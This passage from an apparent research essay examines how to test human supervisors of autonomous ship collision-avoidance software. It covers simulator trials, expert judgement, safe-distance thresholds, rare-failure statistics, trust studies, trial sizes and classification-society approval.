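The navigators' weak forecasts matter for supervision because judging a plan requires foreseeing what other ships will do. AIM has a similar weakness, since it assumes that every other ship will keep its course and speed. In one scenario with two ships meeting head-on, AIM advised one to turn to port while they were still 12 miles apart. It advised the other to turn to starboard, as the rules require. Each suggestion worked if the other ship held its course, but the two together could have created a new conflict. An experiment with one supervised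 ship and recorded traffic would not reveal this problem.

Navigators whose plan matched AIM's advice early in a scenario tended to forgive later mismatches, while those who saw a mismatch early often dismissed the system. A supervisor's response to a bad plan may therefore depend on whether the previous plans were good. Random ordering spreads this effect over the scenarios, but may not do so evenly with only seven people.

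*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) includes a paper on navigators' views of AIM from the same project, so it should not count as a second trial either.

### Who decides what was right

The intervention scores are only as reliable as the experts' verdicts. *Towards Automated Performance Assessment for Maritime Navigation* notes that experts normally judge simulator performance subjectively, and that research suggests these judgements have limited reliability. Using three independent experts helps, but dropping the scenarios on which they disagree removes the ambiguous encounters in which supervisors most need help. In Gothenburg, navigators disagreed about whether one ship was overtaking another or the two were crossing, which changes who has to give way. In Jose and colleagues' explanation trial, three of four officers declined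 the plan for two ships approaching head-on. If experts split the same way, the Storfjorden method would exclude that encounter.

The chosen safe distance can also determine whether a decision counts as right or wrong. Bonser (2024), in *The AMC Test for Maritime Autonomous Navigation Systems*, proposes pass-or-fail scenarios for the navigation software itself, with minimum distances based on industry feedback. A 50-metre vessel has to pass at least one nautical mile away, a 150-metre vessel 1.5 miles and a 250-metre vessel two miles. In the first scenario, a crossing, the checklist calls for action 12 minutes ahead.

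Under these limits, the 30-degree turn in the crossing encounter fails for all three vessels, even if own ship turns at the start. The next table again assumes instant turns.

| Turn at the start | CPA (nautical miles) | 50 m vessel | 150 m vessel | 250 m vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.85 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 45° | 1.43 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 60° | 1.99 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 90° | 3.00 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

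A supervisor who replaces the 30-degree turn with a larger one has intervened needlessly if the limit is half a mile, and correctly if it is one mile. Experimenters must therefore set the limit before the trial and tell participants what it is.

Researchers testing supervisors also have to report the settings of the collision avoidance software. In simulations by Lighthouse (2023), which runs a Swedish shipping research programme, the software took different actions under different settings. A display that helps supervisors understand the software when it is set to turn early may work less well if the owner sets the software to turn late.

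### When failures are rare

Half the plans shown to participants in the Storfjorden test were bad. Software that so often produced bad plans would never be used at sea, and participants who keep seeing bad plans learn to look for them.

Suppose instead that one plan in a hundred is bad, and that a supervisor has 75% sensitivity and specificity, the highest overall scores possible in that experiment. In 1,000 encounters, the supervisor would stop seven or eight of the ten bad plans and interrupt about 250 good ones, so about 97% of the takeovers would be unnecessary. A supervisor who never intervened would be 99% accurate, which makes accuracy almost useless for judging supervisors when failures are rare.

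After seeing hundreds of good plans, real supervisors would probably interrupt fewer of them, which would raise specificity, but they might also miss more of the bad ones. The Storfjorden scores can't show how large these effects would be, because participants arrived rested, knew that something was happening and stayed for only a few minutes. The test leaves out long, quiet watches and failures that trigger no alert.

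A project in the EU's 2025 fellowship call will test supervisors with something closer to a surprise. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, participants will first navigate by hand in a simulator and then supervise an autonomous passage that contains one deliberately flawed decision. Some will also receive training in when to trust the system. The project will compare maritime officers with technically trained people from outside shipping, and is meant to produce a written procedure for intervening, modelled on a captain's night orders. A single flaw is more realistic, but it gives only one observation per person, so the trial would need many people.

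Asking people about trust is easier than waiting for rare failures. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 participants rated their trust as an autonomous ship met a vessel from starboard. Trust grew during routine navigation, fell sharply while the system chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. Participants had more trust in manoeuvres that followed the rules and came at a suitable time than in very early or last-minute ones.

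This suggests that software that turns very early to leave a wide margin could make its supervisor uneasy. But participants could not take control, so nobody knows which drops in trust would have led to a takeover. Losing trust in a last-minute turn is also reasonable. A trial should therefore aim for trust that falls when the plan is bad, and the best evidence of that is how people use the controls.

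### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators are well established for training bridge crews, but *Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges* describes their use for testing new bridge technology as less explored. An image that looks realistic enough to an officer may still mislead software trained to recognise real ships. If the software misses a simulated yacht, the cause may be how the yacht was drawn.

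*Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks* (2021) proposes making the simulator's images more realistic before the detection software processes them. One neural network translates simulated images into realistic ones, and another translates them back. The two are trained together to recover the original image, so engineers don't need matching photographs of every simulated scene. The software's detections are then sent to the simulator, where a supervisor would see realistic detection errors. Engineers would still have to check that the conversion doesn't remove a small boat or add one that wasn't there.

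The Storfjorden experiment avoided this problem by having no detection software, but this also meant that a missed ship was never the reason for a bad plan. The researchers suggest future scenarios in which the system doesn't know about every relevant vessel. Some participants would see only the planned route, and others would also see which ships the system had taken into account. This would directly test whether showing detected objects helps people notice a missing one.

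Another limit of recorded traffic is that ships replaying their old tracks can't respond when a supervisor turns early or slows down. In Gothenburg, people steered all three ships and could react to each other, but no two runs were alike. A trial could use recorded traffic to compare displays, and ships steered by people to check whether the result holds when other ships react.

### From a test to an approval

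Approval of navigation software has so far focused on the machine. Bonser cites a 2022 demonstration in which Samsung's system made 29 avoidance manoeuvres on a training ship in Korean waters. Even if all 29 were faultless, a system that fails one time in ten would do as well about 5% of the time. The demonstration also provides no evidence about how well a supervisor would have noticed a failure.

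Bonser proposes 80 scenarios: 32 in open sea, 8 in restricted visibility, 20 near the coast and 20 in complex navigation. The software sails each one with all three vessel sizes, which makes 240 runs. A computer can repeat them overnight after every change, but one human supervisor would need 100 hours at 25 minutes a run, as in Gothenburg.

Engineers could use automated tests to select scenarios for supervisor trials. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that generates encounters, scores the software's response and then creates more encounters of the kind the software handles badly. A human tester reviews the results and examines individual cases. The encounters that the software nearly fails would suit a supervisor trial because they resemble its real weaknesses more closely than errors invented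 by hand.

Vasanthan and colleagues, citing DNV, the Korean Register and Bureau Veritas, write that classification societies' guidelines follow a principle of equivalence, which requires an unconventional design to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Applied to the human-machine interface, this would mean that the supervisor and the software together must do as well as an officer on an ordinary bridge. But nobody has a good measure of how well that officer does. Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to capture and that terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" are hard to convert into numbers.

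Existing approval procedures can help with part of this testing. SOLAS requires type approval for navigation equipment, and an international standard sets out test methods and expected results for integrated navigation systems. An inspector can verify the interface duties in the IMO Code similarly, for example by checking that the display names the station in control and that the override works when the main computer has stopped. An inspector can't establish whether a supervisor has "ample time and sufficient information" by looking at the equipment, because that depends on people.

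Software updates complicate any approval. Vasanthan and colleagues note that current rules require makers to consider design changes but don't explicitly require new software tests. Suppose an update makes the ship turn two minutes later than before. The display may look identical, but a supervisor who has learned the old timing could mistake the delay for a failure and intervene. A classification society could ask for a short supervisor trial whenever an update changes when or how the ship manoeuvres.

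### A trial that could convince

Most maritime trials are far too small to justify approving a display. Jose and colleagues had four participants, the Storfjorden trial had seven and the Gothenburg trial had 19. The 34 navigators in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* are a large group by comparison. In a test with four bad plans, like Storfjorden's, a person who catches only half of all bad plans still has a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four.

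Supervisors must catch 59 bad plans in a row for a trial to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. That takes 59 people if each can be surprised only once. Comparing two displays takes more people. If supervisors catch 60% of bad plans with the old display and 80% with the new one, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several scenarios would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

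The comparison group should use the display the ship would otherwise have, with the same traffic and plans. A third group should navigate by hand to provide a baseline for testing equivalence. All three groups need practice first, so that the trial doesn't measure how people cope with an unfamiliar screen. They should include licensed officers from several countries, since all the navigators in Gothenburg were Swedish men.

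Most plans in the test should be good, and the bad ones should have different causes, such as a turn that is too small, a fishing vessel treated as a cargo ship, or a yacht that the sensors missed. At least one failure should occur after a long quiet period and trigger no alert. Some runs should be at night, in fog or in heavy weather, because supervisors need the display least in a calm fjord with good visibility.

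The experimenters should publish sensitivity and specificity separately, with the time of each intervention and the passing distance that followed. Recording the distance would reveal takeovers like the two in Storfjorden, where the participants believed they had acted well. It would also settle some arguments about whether an intervention was needed, because the simulator can replay the encounter with the software left in control and the two distances can be compared. The same scores would show whether the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed with transparency layers leads supervisors to accept bad plans.

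A display that passes could then be tested at sea with a full crew aboard. The supervisor ashore would record each decision to intervene without controlling the ship, and experts would compare those decisions with what the officers on the bridge did. Real failures would be too rare to measure sensitivity this way, but a few months of ordinary traffic would show how often a supervisor wants to interrupt a good plan. A simulator full of difficult encounters is bound to exaggerate that rate.
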